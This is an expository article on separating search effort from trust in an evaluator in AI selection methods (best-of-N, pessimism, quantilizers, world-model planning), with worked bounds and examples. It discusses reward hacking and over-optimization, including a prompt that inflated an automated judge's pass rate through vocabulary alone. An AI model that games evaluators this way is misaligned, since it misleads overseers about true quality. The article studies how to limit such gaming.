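# Setting search effort and trust in the evaluator separately in AI systems

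## What search effort and trust in an evaluator are

Many AI systems produce an output by generating several possibilities and selecting one. For example, a language model writes fifty solutions to a mathematics problem, a second program scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A robot controller considers a few hundred sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one predicted to end closest to the goal. The possibilities are called *candidates*, the model that generates them is the *base policy*, and whatever scores them is the *evaluator*. The evaluator's score only approximates the *true objective*, which is what people want from the output.

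One kind of evaluator is a *reward model*, a trained model that gives a whole answer a score meant to predict its quality. Others are test suites, which run a program and count the tests it passes, and proof checkers, which accept or reject formal proofs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe selection with a reward model mathematically. Their base policy is a probability distribution over responses, a true reward *r*\* measures how good each response is, and a reward model *r̂* estimates *r*\*. The system can draw responses and look up *r̂* for each, but it has no access to *r*\*. How well it can do depends on the accuracy of *r̂* and on *coverage*, which is how much probability the base policy already gives to good answers. Coverage matters because selection can only return answers that the base policy generates.

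### Three uses of an evaluator

Reranking, also called *best-of-N*, is the simplest method. The base policy writes N complete answers, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The scores don't affect what the base policy writes, which keeps the answers varied, as Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. However, reranking fails when the base policy rarely produces a correct answer.

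Step-by-step search uses the evaluator earlier, as a *process verifier*, a model that scores partial solutions. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes the standard version, beam search. The system holds a fixed number of partial solutions (the width), the base policy continues each of them in several ways (the branching), and the verifier scores all the continuations. The system keeps the best few and repeats until the solutions are complete. This concentrates computation on promising partial solutions, but a single score that is too low can permanently remove a good branch, and one that is too high can send more computation to a dead end.

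In planning, the evaluator is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that search for actions leading to a goal image. One of these planners, the cross-entropy method, draws 300 action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with the world model, and keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance from the goal. It then centres the next 300 draws on those 30. In the standard setting, it repeats this for 30 rounds before the robot moves.

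### Two quantities and the forms they take

*Search effort* is how much the system looks for options. The *trust setting* is the parameter or rule that limits how much an evaluator's score can influence the system's choice.

Best-of-N sets both search effort and trust in the evaluator with one number, N. At N = 1 the evaluator has no influence, and at N = 10,000 it picks one answer out of ten thousand. An engineer who raises N because the problem is hard also gives the evaluator's scores more influence over the final answer, however good or bad those scores are.

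Soft best-of-n, one of the methods that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, has two parameters, n and λ. It draws n answers and picks one at random, giving each a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. At λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At any finite λ, an answer that scores one point above another is e^λ times as likely to be picked, regardless of n.

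Fadeeva and colleagues do something similar for step-by-step search, using a verifier-trust exponent, α. Their method aims to produce each solution with probability proportional to P × V^α, where P is its probability under the base policy and V is the verifier's estimate that it is correct. Suppose the base policy writes two solutions equally often, and the verifier's estimates for them are 0.9 and 0.6. At α = 0 they remain equally likely. At α = 1 the split is 60 to 40, at α = 5 it is 88 to 12, and at α = 20 the second solution almost never appears. If the verifier's estimates are accurate probabilities, α = 1 gives exactly the distribution of solutions the base policy would produce when it is correct. Higher values give the verifier's estimates more weight. The number of solutions, N, and the cap on proposals at each step, C, are separate settings.

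Effort and trust are not perfectly separate, because λ has no effect when there is only one sample to choose from. A trust setting is better understood as a ceiling that the evaluator's influence approaches as the search grows. Khalaf and colleagues consider soft best-of-n's two tuning parameters a drawback. They propose an alternative that draws a random number of samples and has one parameter, so effort and trust can no longer be set separately.

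| Quantity | Form | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort | Samples | How many complete candidates the system draws |
| Search effort | Width and depth | How many partial solutions it keeps, and how far it extends them |
| Search effort | Planning updates | How many rounds of improvement a plan gets before the system acts |
| Search effort | Reasoning budget | How long one line of reasoning may run |
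| Trust setting | Exponent or temperature | How steeply the chance of selection rises with the score |
| Trust setting | Penalty | How much a candidate loses where the evaluator is likely to be wrong |
| Trust setting | Cutoff | The level above which a higher score brings no further advantage |
| Trust setting | Horizon limit | How many predicted steps the system relies on before it looks at the world again |
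| Trust setting | Frequency of intervention | How often the evaluator may discard candidates during generation |

The reasoning budget differs from the other forms of effort because a longer line of reasoning doesn't give an outside evaluator more candidates to choose among. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish lengthening one line of reasoning from drawing more candidates, and note that a system can do both.

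Penalties are the usual way of putting *pessimism* into practice, which means lowering a score, or limiting its influence, where the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Tian and colleagues train a small network to work out, from the states a world model predicts, which actions would connect them. If the answer disagrees with the actions in the plan, the planner adds the mismatch, multiplied by a weight λ, to the plan's predicted cost. (Confusingly, a larger λ means less trust here and more trust in soft best-of-n.)

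A horizon limit is harder to classify, because looking further ahead takes more computation and also relies on more predictions. In Chen (2026), *When More Planning Hurts*, the planner looks three, five or seven blocks ahead, with five commands in a block, but executes only one block before it takes in new images and plans again. A published controller for the same world model executes all 25 planned commands before replanning, so it depends much more on its predictions being right. How often a verifier intervenes is also hard to classify. Chen, Lu and colleagues let the verifier act once every *g* steps. Their method is beam search when *g* = 1 and best-of-N when *g* equals the length of a full solution. Raising *g* reduces computation but also gives the verifier fewer chances to steer, so it changes both search effort and trust in the verifier.

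### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an evaluator is unbiased, so its errors on any given candidate average out to zero. The candidate with the highest score will still, on average, be worse than its score, because choosing the top score favours candidates that were scored too high as well as candidates that are good. Smith and Winkler (2006), writing for decision analysts, named this effect the optimizer's curse.

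In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The figure is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general argument. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

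Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. If the true values are instead −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54, a figure that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. Errors that the candidates share also do less harm. If the error is entirely shared, so that the evaluator adds the same constant to every score, it ranks the candidates exactly as the true objective would (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

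The winner's curse can occur even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a system that tests a change to itself and keeps the change if it measures as an improvement. If the change makes things worse by *e* and the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation *e*, then when the change passes, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.53*e* on average. The system therefore records a harmful change as a gain about half the size of the actual harm, on average.

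Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate toward what is typical for such options before comparing them. This corrects the tendency for the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, but it often doesn't change which option is chosen. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options come from the same source, the correction shrinks every estimate in the same proportion, so the same option wins. It changes the winner only when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the calculation is often intractable and depends on prior assumptions that match the world.

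True quality can fall short of the score and still rise with more search, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Expected quality then rises with the score, at a rate equal to quality's share of the total variance. If the variances are equal, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. More search still helps in this case, but quality rises by less than the increase in score. Expected quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as being concentrated among the highest scores.

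That fall is called *over-optimization*, where more search raises the evaluator's score but worsens performance on the true objective. Gao and colleagues used the term for what they measured in language models, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it the same way. An imperfect evaluator does not always lead to over-optimization. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise as search increases.

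*Reward hacking* is the broader term for getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing and cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or loophole, and says the boundary is fuzzy. Reward hacking can occur without a drop in quality. Wahi reports a revised prompt that raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that an automated judge scored higher, while precision at the underlying task, finding defects, did not change. Khalaf and colleagues instead use "reward hacking" for the rise and fall itself.

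### One flawed answer in a thousand

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers from a base policy has a flaw that the evaluator mistakenly gives the top score, and that the evaluator ranks all other answers correctly. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever the N answers include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100, 63% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 10,000. The evaluator is the same at every N, and it would judge 99.9% of randomly chosen answers correctly.

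Another rule is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top 1% by score. Flawed answers make up 0.1% of what the base policy writes, and all of them land in that top 1%, so they make up a tenth of it. The risk stays at about 10% whether the system draws a thousand answers or a million. At N = 100, the top 1% is a single answer, so the rule is the same as best-of-N. Demski and Garrabrant, who discuss this kind of rule as quantilization, compare it to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one. Calculating the rule's error bound requires only the average error over ordinary answers, not knowledge of which answers are bad. Huang and colleagues call a method *scaling-monotonic* if its guarantee does not get worse as search effort grows. In this example, the top-1%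 rule has that property and best-of-N does not.

The top-1% rule is a disadvantage when the evaluator is right. If the one answer in 1,000 is instead the only correct solution to a hard problem, and the evaluator scores it highest, best-of-N finds it 63% of the time at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 10,000. The top-1% rule returns it about 10% of the time, and a larger search does not help. Because the rule ignores differences among the top scores, it is as likely to return a rare success as an equally rare flaw.

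A designer who looks only at the scores cannot tell these two situations apart, so it is hard to know how to set each quantity. Khalaf and colleagues can find the best value of λ, but their procedure needs a sample of answers with true quality scores. Auditing a setting afterward is difficult for the same reason. It requires a *held-out check*, a test of quality that the search never saw and could not optimize, because over-optimization by definition pushes the evaluator's own scores higher than ever. Another question is who should control the two settings. Demski and Garrabrant observe that somebody has to choose the acceptable level of risk and the set of answers to treat as ordinary, and that loosening the cutoff will seem to improve performance, possibly until the system suddenly fails. Whoever is responsible for the system's performance therefore always has a reason to loosen it.

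## Theory: picking the best of many answers

Rules like the top-1% rule come from work on making AI agents safe when nobody can specify their goals perfectly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a *quantilizer* and proved a limit on the harm it can do. Most of the later results on best-of-N use the same limit in different notation.

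### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, and a utility function that ranks them. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of acting on the base distribution, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

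To prove the bound, let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be its cost, which is never negative. A random pick from the top fraction q uses the base probabilities of the actions in that fraction, divided by q so that they add up to one, and gives every other action probability zero. No action therefore has a probability above D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's. The choice doesn't depend on the cost function, so the bound also holds for costs that nobody specified.

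The assumption that costs can't be negative matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into a part the designer wrote down and a part the designer left out. If the unwritten part can only subtract, some quantilizer always has the best worst-case guarantee. If it can also add up to some amount c, the guarantee weakens by c(1 − q)/q. If it can add without limit, the guarantee disappears. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, so the original guarantee would limit a 0.5-quantilizer's expected hidden cost to twice zero, which is still zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer that happens to select the harmful half loses 100 every time, which is the most the weakened guarantee allows when c is 100 and q is 0.5.

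Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed scores. On all three, they beat an agent trained to maximize the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, one quantilizer, with q = 0.01, was clearly better on one task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

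Demski and Garrabrant say somebody has to choose q and a safe base distribution, and the theorem doesn't help with either choice. It only limits the risk of disaster to 1/q times the risk under the base distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution cause a disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000, which may be tolerable. If they cause one in a thousand, the limit rises to one in ten. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that a great deal depends on the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the factors of 1/q can multiply over a series of choices. In a language-model system, the base policy supplies the base distribution, including any bad behavior it has learned.

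### Why best-of-N has a best N

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward a system loses when it uses an imperfect evaluator to choose an answer. They measure the loss against a *comparator*, a better way of answering the same prompt. This loss, called *regret*, is the comparator's average true reward minus the system's. Two quantities determine how small the regret can be.

The evaluator's mean squared error, ε², is the average of (r̂ − r\*)² over answers that the base policy writes, so ε is the typical size of an error on an ordinary answer. The coverage coefficient, C, is the comparator's probability of giving an answer divided by the base policy's, averaged over the comparator's answers. A larger C means worse coverage. For example, if the base policy is right 10% of the time and the comparator gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, every ratio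 is 10 and C = 10.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and with constants and logarithms dropped, their bound on best-of-N's regret is

regret ≲ C/N + √(Nε²).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers. It falls as N grows because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term is the loss from the evaluator's errors. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it draws it, and the chance of drawing a given answer in N tries is at most N times its base probability. The mean squared error on the returned answers is therefore at most N times that on ordinary ones, or Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. This is Taylor's argument with N in place of 1/q.

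Suppose C = 10 and ε = 0.01, so that the evaluator is typically off by one hundredth of the reward range. At N = 100, both terms equal 0.1. At N = 10,000, the second term reaches 1, which is the entire reward range, so the bound gives no guarantee.

A bound can be loose, but Huang and colleagues prove that this one isn't. For any N, there is a problem on which best-of-N does lose about √(Nε²). A simple construction shows how. Let one answer in N be worse than the rest by √(Nε²), and let the evaluator miss the difference and score it slightly above them. The mean squared error is then exactly ε², and best-of-N returns the bad answer about 63% of the time. At N = 100 the bad answers make up 1% of the total and are overrated by 0.1. At N = 10,000 they are one in 10,000 and overrated by the full range. Both evaluators have the same ε, and a test on a few hundred ordinary answers would hardly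 distinguish them. (They are different evaluators, however. No single evaluator has to follow the worst case as N rises.)

Because N controls both how much the system searches and how far it trusts the evaluator, it has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough that the system picks from ordinary answers, where the evaluator is reliable. The best compromise is N of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3), or 0.1 in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of N can improve how this regret depends on ε. They also prove that no method of any kind can guarantee a regret below about ¼√(Cε²). In the example, √(Cε²) is 0.03, so there is a gap between the regret of best-of-N and this lower bound.

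The gap doesn't arise on every task. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum when the *largest* ratio between comparator and base policy is small, and not only the average. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the largest and average ratios are the same, as in the example where every ratio was 10. A gap can arise only when the ratio varies between answers. If the comparator matches the base policy except that 10% of the time it gives an answer that the base policy writes once in 1,000 tries, the average ratio is about 11 and the largest is 100. Huang and colleagues suspect that the lack of a gap on right-or-wrong tasks explains why their own method, with its trust setting tuned, often had no statistically significant advantage on them over best-of-N with N fixed at 8,192.

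### Separating N from β

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a second parameter, β, for trust. It aims to return answers from the distribution that maximizes

average evaluator score − β × (chi-squared divergence from the base policy).

The chi-squared divergence here is half the average of (new probability / base probability − 1)² over the base policy's answers. It is zero when the system behaves like the base policy and grows quickly when the system often returns answers that are rare under the base policy. A larger β therefore keeps the system closer to the base policy and gives the evaluator less influence.

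The best distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, max(0, r̂ − t)/β, where r̂ is the answer's score and t is a cutoff. The system never returns answers that score below t, and above t the weight rises linearly with the score.

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t (the normalizing constant) at which the weights of those N answers average exactly 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
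3. Compute M = (1 − t)/β, the largest weight that any answer could have.
4. Draw fresh answers one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first that passes.
5. If none of N answers passes, return one more draw from the base policy as it comes.

Suppose the base policy writes four kinds of answer equally often, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the system returns the best kind 75% of the time and the second-best 25%. M is 5, so the system accepts about one draw in five. With β = 1, the cutoff is below zero and the system returns all four kinds, from 17.5% of the time for the lowest-scoring to 32.5% for the highest. With β = 0.01, it always returns the best kind.

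That target distribution doesn't depend on N. Drawing more answers gives a better estimate of the cutoff and makes the system less likely to run out of draws, but it doesn't make the system greedier. No answer can become more than M times as common as it was under the base policy, and M is at most about 1/β. The corresponding limit is 1/q in a quantilizer and N in best-of-N, where it rises with every extra draw.

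Once N is larger than about 1/β, the regret is at most about

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

The second term is the regret from too much caution, and the third is the regret from too much trust. They balance at β = ε/√C, where all three terms equal √(Cε²), so the method reaches the optimum that Huang and colleagues proved. In the example, this gives β ≈ 0.003, N ≈ 316 and regret on the order of 0.03.

| N | Best-of-N: C/N | Best-of-N: √(Nε²) | Best-of-N: sum | Pessimism, β ≈ 0.003: sum of three terms |
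|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | too few draws for the guarantee |
| 316 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

These figures show how the bounds scale, but they aren't forecasts, because the missing constants could easily change them severalfold. The constant last column shows that the method is scaling-monotonic. Huang and colleagues note that actual performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below it.

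The improvement also requires more computation, 316 draws instead of 100. Any method that reaches the optimum needs at least about 1/ε draws, which is 100 here.

### Why the penalty is chi-squared

A more common way to keep a system near its base policy is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more often the system returns an answer than the base policy would. The logarithm makes this penalty weak for rare answers. If the system always returns an answer that the base policy writes once in 1,000 tries, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is about 500. For a one-in-a-million answer, the figures are 13.8 and about 500,000.

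An evaluator with mean squared error ε² can have a squared error of up to ε²/p on an answer of probability p, because rare answers hardly affect the average. As p shrinks, this maximum grows in proportion to 1/p, as chi-squared does, while KL barely changes. Huang and colleagues report that this is why a KL penalty can miss the optimal guarantee whatever value of β the designer picks.

Sampling exactly from the distribution that is best under a KL penalty can also take a huge amount of computation. This distribution multiplies base probabilities by e^(r̂/β), a weight that can be as high as e^(1/β), and rejection sampling takes about that many draws. At β = 0.003, this is more than 10^130. Soft best-of-n avoids this by choosing among a fixed number of draws, so it only approximates the KL distribution.

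### How often true quality can turn

The four curves that Khalaf and colleagues describe, in which true quality changes direction at most once, come from a theorem about selection rules in which raising one parameter steadily shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n is one of these rules. A limit of one change in direction would be convenient because a designer who found a peak could stop looking.

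As worded, the theorem is too strong. It allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, and there is a simple counterexample. Suppose answers are ranked by the evaluator's score, and those between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th have a true reward of 1, while all others have a true reward of 0. Best-of-N's expected true reward is then 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N. It changes direction twice as N grows, rising from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falling to about 0.05 near N = 45, then rising again to 0.63 at N = 1,000 and above 0.99 at N = 10,000.

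In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that does hold. Their calibration curve plots average true quality against the percentile of the evaluator's score. As N grows, the true reward of best-of-N can't have more turning points than this curve. So if the curve has a single peak, the true reward has at most one peak as N grows. In the example above, the calibration curve goes up, down and up again, and so does the true reward.

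The correction affects HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing a setting. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both evaluator scores and true rewards, and converts the scores to percentiles. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so one labelled sample is enough to calculate the expected true reward at every n. HedgeTune then finds the n where the slope of the expected true reward is zero. For soft best-of-n, it holds n fixed and finds the λ at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers. A designer needs the labels only once and could get them from a stronger, more expensive judge. But a zero slope marks the best setting only if there is a single peak. In the two-turn example, the procedure could return N = 3 or the low point near 45.

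Khalaf and colleagues' one-parameter method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as percentiles are, the result is within 0.007 in KL divergence of the distribution that is best under a KL penalty. Even spacing also avoids the exponential growth in the number of answers needed, because the highest-scoring answers become only about μ times as common as before. The method is elegant and needs little compute, but it approximates the same distribution that Huang and colleagues criticize.

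### What an average error can hide

Huang and colleagues' guarantees all depend on ε², the evaluator's mean squared error over ordinary answers, which designers have to estimate. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that it gives the top score to one answer in 10,000 that deserves the lowest. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, the value in the worked example. A test on 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of including no such answer, in which case it would put the error at zero. The theorem would still hold, but a designer who relied on that estimate would set β far too low.

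Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to evaluator errors that such tests miss, because it depends almost entirely on the highest scores, which the tests sample least. Gui and colleagues point out that at N = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of scores. In one of their simulations, best-of-N did worse than a random pick even though the evaluator's rank accuracy was 0.83.

Their analysis also shows that the outcome depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed. With the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues consider, true quality keeps rising toward its maximum as N grows. With noise that has somewhat fatter tails (the Laplace distribution), quality levels off. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the highest scores eventually reflect only extreme errors, and quality returns to the base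 policy's average. The worst case is an evaluator whose errors are largest on bad answers, because even normal noise can then make best-of-N worse than random selection.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group averages matter most at small N and the spreads matter most at large N. When correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first improves and then falls toward zero. The two sides draw level at roughly

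N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ).

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, the danger point is about 7. It rises to about 3,000 if the second spread is 1.25 instead. A modest change in the evaluator can move the danger point by a factor of about 400, so a value of N that worked with one evaluator is a poor guide for another.

Yano and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The system fits two bell curves to the scores it has seen, treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and stops when it reaches the estimated crossover. This works only if the evaluator is right on average for the prompt at hand, which can't be determined from scores alone.

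Gui and colleagues tested public sets of answers and found that bad tails were rare and occurred only in code generation.

### Is best-of-N really suboptimal?

The most direct challenge to Huang and colleagues is *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* by Sriraman and Block (2026), one of whom was also a coauthor of Huang's. Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong target, because people who train reward models usually have only comparisons between pairs of answers, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists. They instead measure *win rate*, the chance that a judge prefers the system's answer to a fresh one from the base policy. They measure the evaluator's error as how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better.

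By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm, and chi-squared pessimism can be arbitrarily worse. Pessimism depends on the size of score gaps, which win rate ignores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, best-of-N makes the same choices, while pessimism with the same β becomes much greedier. A value of β chosen for one reward model may therefore be too greedy or too cautious for another whose scores are scaled differently.

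Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N still does harm when N is too large. They propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the best N/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its regret has one part that depends on coverage at M, one that equals M times the evaluator's error, and one that shrinks as 1/N, so increasing N again can't increase trust in the evaluator. The method is much simpler than rejection sampling, but they expect best-of-N to remain dominant where protection against a large N isn't needed.

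The disagreement is about whether the size of a mistake matters. Win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each as a single loss. Sriraman and Block themselves say that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare answers with large differences in reward, which hardly affect win rates. Win rate seems a reasonable target for a system that writes birthday messages, but average reward is the better measure for one that runs commands on a server, where one answer in a thousand may delete the data.

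Two other papers from 2026 accept pessimism but question how much to apply. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls penalties that favour typical answers overly conservative, because they exclude better answers that are only slightly unusual. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed penalty suits every prompt. Their method adjusts the penalty between the KL and chi-squared forms based on the top scores for each prompt. If few answers score near the maximum, it moves toward KL and chooses more aggressively. If many do, it moves toward chi-squared. They call the second case heavy-tailed, a use of the term unrelated to Gui and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors. The adjustment uses only the evaluator's scores, so a rare success and a rare flaw with the same score lead to the same penalty. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate behind the adjustment is noisy with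 fewer than 50 answers.

Pessimism can fail when the system has to learn the reward from examples. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a system that keeps every reward function consistent with its data and gives each answer the lowest value that any of them assigns. In one of the paper's examples, both candidates get a value of zero, so the system can't pick out the good one. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) is a more favourable extension that adds formal privacy protection for the reward model's training data and still matches Huang and colleagues' best possible regret.

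### Setting β and N

For pessimism, the theory recommends setting β to about ε/√C, with ε in the same units as the evaluator's scores. N should be as large as the budget permits, and at least several times 1/β to allow for the logarithm. More computing power justifies raising N but not changing β, while a more accurate evaluator justifies lowering β.

Harder problems call for both more search and more trust in the evaluator. If good answers become rarer, so that C rises from 10 to 1,000, the best β falls from 0.003 to 0.0003 and the required N rises from about 316 to about 3,160. The lower β means that the system trusts the evaluator more, which it must do to pick out a rare good answer. Regret is then on the order of 0.3 instead of 0.03. The theory therefore supports increasing trust on hard problems, as long as the greater risk is acceptable.

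The method's weakness is that nobody knows ε and C exactly. In the worked example, setting β three times too high or too low raises the sum of the three terms from 0.09 to 0.14. A tenfold error raises it to 0.35, which is worse than best-of-N with a good N. Best-of-N has the same problem, since an N that is ten times too large gives 0.33. ε and C also vary from prompt to prompt, so a single β is a compromise. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly found that no single setting of soft best-of-N in robot control was best on every measure and for every type of error.

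Getting around this requires labels. People or a trusted checker can grade a random sample of the base policy's answers, and the average squared difference between those grades and the evaluator's scores estimates ε². On right-or-wrong tasks, C is roughly one divided by the share of correct answers. On other tasks, C depends on an unobservable comparator, so it is more practical to try several values of β on labelled prompts and keep the one that works best.

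The sample has to be large enough to include the answers that the setting will favour. At β = 0.003, the system can make an answer about 316 times as common, so flaws that occur once in 316 answers matter a great deal. It takes about 950 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing such a flaw at least once. Grading the highest-scoring answers is more efficient than grading random ones. Gui and colleagues do this in their audit, using half of the labelled data to choose a cap on N and the other half to check that the cap helps.

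They also prove that no finite pool of answers can show that best-of-N is safe at an N larger than the pool. For example, a team that has graded 256 answers per prompt has no evidence about whether best-of-N is safe at N = 10,000. Setting trust separately makes this limit less serious. If a flaw occurs once in 10,000 answers, pessimism with β = 0.003 returns it at most about 3% of the time however far the search goes, while best-of-N at N = 10,000 may return it 63% of the time.

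## Theory: planning with a learned model of the world

The guarantees for best-of-N and pessimism rely on a limit to how much more common an answer can become than it is under the base policy. A planner with a world model has no such limit, because it builds its own candidates. In the cross-entropy method that Tian and colleagues study, each round can make a favoured kind of plan about ten times as common. After three of the 30 rounds, the planner may be drawing most of its plans from a region that held one plan in a thousand at the start. If the world model wrongly predicts a good outcome for some strange sequence of movements, the planner can reach that sequence by improving the predicted outcome a little each round, without having to find it by luck.

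A planner also relies on its evaluator many times for each candidate plan. A reward model scores a finished answer once, but a world model predicts each later step from its own prediction of the previous one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If each prediction has a 1% chance of going wrong, the model gets all of a 10-step plan right 90% of the time, but all of a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still lists compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

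### When deeper search makes play worse

Researchers first used board games to study the harm from looking too far ahead. In these games, the program has the exact rules and only its evaluator is unreliable. A typical program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. This procedure is called minimax, and until about 1980 almost everyone believed that searching deeper with it gave better play.

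Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper can lead to worse moves. In an infinite family of games, if the evaluator's errors are independent, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Repeatedly taking the highest and lowest of many noisy scores tends to give all the available moves the same value, so the program chooses among them at random.

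*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found that the effect also occurs in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. Two players take turns cutting a board of random 1s and 0s in half and discarding one half. If the last remaining square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluator counts the 1s that are left. When 14 moves remain and only one of the two available moves is correct, a program that looks one move ahead chooses it 60% of the time. Looking ten moves ahead lowers this to 54%, and looking twelve ahead lowers it to 50%, no better than chance, even though the evaluator is much more accurate late in the game. At thirteen, the search gets close enough to the end to be right every time.

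Nau then changed only how the board is filled in. Each move gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions therefore tend to be about equally strong, as in chess. In simulations of this version, again with 14 moves left, looking ten moves ahead instead of one *raised* the share of correct choices from 88% to 97%.

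The error formulas in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) help explain the difference. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the program and offers two moves, and the evaluator misjudges any position with probability e = 0.1. Searching one level deeper on the program's own turn changes the error as follows.

| The program's two moves | How the search goes wrong | Error |
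|---|---|---|
| Both win | The evaluator misjudges both | e² = 1% |
| One wins, one loses | It misjudges the winning move only | e(1 − e) = 9% |
| Both lose | It overrates at least one | 1 − (1 − e)² = 19% |

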